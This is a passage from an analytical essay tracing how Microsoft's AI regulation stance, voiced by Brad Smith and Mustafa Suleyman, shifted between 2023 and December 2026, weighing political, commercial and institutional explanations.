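Suleyman's main statement as head of Microsoft AI was *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), published on November 6, 2025. In it, he asked what kind of AI the world really wants, and he defined superintelligence as AI that far exceeds human performance at all tasks. He was clearly speaking for his division, since the essay appeared among the announcements on Microsoft AI's website and he told reporters the same day about a new superintelligence team that he would lead.

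Suleyman also signed a version of the essay for Project Syndicate as chief executive of Microsoft AI. In it, he wrote that "our goal" was a superintelligence that was contained, aligned with human values and focused on human well-being (Suleyman, 2025). Containment had been a theme of his before he joined Microsoft. In 2023, however, he had wanted governments and an outside panel to oversee companies like his, whereas Microsoft would have to keep the essay's promise by itself.

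Albergotti (2025) reports in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that the team would put human control ahead of maximum capability, and that Suleyman called accelerating at all costs "a crazy suicide mission." If a rival then released a more capable system with weaker controls, Microsoft would have to accept losing customers or relax its policy. Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience* describes a further promise to stop if the systems endangered humanity. That promise would depend on the judgment of a Microsoft employee, who would decide when the danger was great enough.

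By September 2026, Suleyman seems to have accepted that one company's restraint was not enough. Duprey (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI CEO Agrees* that Suleyman cited a security breach as proof that the industry had lost control of its technology, and that he wanted rivals to coordinate before a worse one. Voluntary coordination can start at once, but any company can leave when restraint starts to hurt it. Smith's proposal three months later would bind them all by law, including Suleyman's team.

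### Why the emphasis changed

Federal lobbying disclosures are of limited help here because a company has to report what it spent and which issues and bills it lobbied on, but not which side it took. A filing that lists a licensing bill would look the same whether Microsoft supported or opposed the bill. Public statements and their dates are better evidence, but they can show only when Smith changed his requests, so his reasons have to be inferred.

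The new administration is the best explanation for the change in early 2025. Smith wrote his essay on competitiveness less than three weeks before Trump took office, and addressed it to him. A request for a federal licensing agency would have had little chance with officials who wanted to remove restrictions on AI. Politics also helps explain the timing of the December 2026 plan, which Smith published before talks with members of a newly elected Congress, according to Focal News. By then Trump had persuaded six leading AI companies to accept voluntary safety standards, which he called "morally binding."

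But the plan goes much further than what Trump had offered. His June 2026 order ruled out mandatory licensing, while Smith wanted compulsory tests and said that self-regulation "seldom sustains public trust." A company interested only in pleasing the president could have praised the voluntary standards. The election also can't explain why Microsoft left an international agency out of its May 2024 plan, eight months before Trump returned to office.

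Microsoft's commercial interests clearly influenced what it asked for in 2025. Faster permits, more electricians and an end to the chip caps would all help a company that was building datacenters and exporting AI. But Microsoft already sold AI and cloud computing in 2023, when Smith wanted both to be licensed, and it was still building datacenters in December 2026. Its commercial interests therefore cannot by themselves explain why he moved away from regulation and then back.

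Critics have a different commercial explanation for the return. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, argued that the company had double standards and that its push for rules looked like an attempt to make it harder for smaller rivals to compete. The first charge deserves an answer, because Microsoft could adopt some of its proposals without waiting for Congress. The second fits the proposals less well. Most small developers would avoid the tests because their models would be below the frontier or have open weights, while a limit on private compute would affect Microsoft directly. The customer checks are a better example for the critics, since a large cloud company can afford them more easily than a small one.

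The need for public trust gives Microsoft another commercial reason to want regulation. A bank may hesitate to buy AI agents if it thinks they might break into someone else's computers, and a government test could reassure it. Profit can therefore be a reason to support or oppose strict rules, depending on what customers fear most at the time.

The failure of the licensing bills would also help explain why Smith stopped proposing licenses. In September 2023, he called the Blumenthal-Hawley framework a strong and positive step, but Congress never turned it into a licensing law, and by 2025 he might reasonably have decided to ask for things he could get. The bills' failure would not explain why he told Cruz that preapproval would be harmful, since he could have stayed neutral on an idea that already had little chance of becoming law. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law in December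 2026, when he made his most demanding proposal in three years.

Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI changed too late to explain the retreat. Goldman and Kahn's *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (2025) said the original deal had restricted what Suleyman could do when he arrived. The companies renegotiated it in October 2025, and Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described the new team as an attempt to catch up in an expensive race. By then, Smith's essay on competitiveness was ten months old and his warning against preapproval was five months old. Smith also asked for government testing a year later, which would have been less likely if becoming a frontier developer had made Microsoft more hostile to regulation.

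The best explanation for the missing international body is that Microsoft genuinely changed its mind. In 2023 Smith thought high-risk AI might need agencies modeled on ICAO. After the workshop with outside specialists, Microsoft concluded that the functions mattered more than the choice of institutional model, and designed a system in which national governments carried out those functions. It has kept this approach through a change of president and its own return to supporting strict domestic regulation. Smith's call in October for Britain to lead on global rules is compatible with this approach, because countries can agree on common rules without creating an agency to enforce them.

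There is less evidence that Smith changed his mind about domestic regulation in 2025. He still asked for standards and a federal framework at the hearing where he warned against preapproval, and Microsoft kept testing its models under its own rules. He more likely thought that the Trump administration would reject licensing and that Microsoft would lose support on exports and electricity by arguing about it. The incidents of 2026 then made strict rules easier to defend and probably made the danger seem more real to him. In his December essay he wrote that "AI is slipping beyond our control", a warning that would have been out of place in his January 2025 essay.
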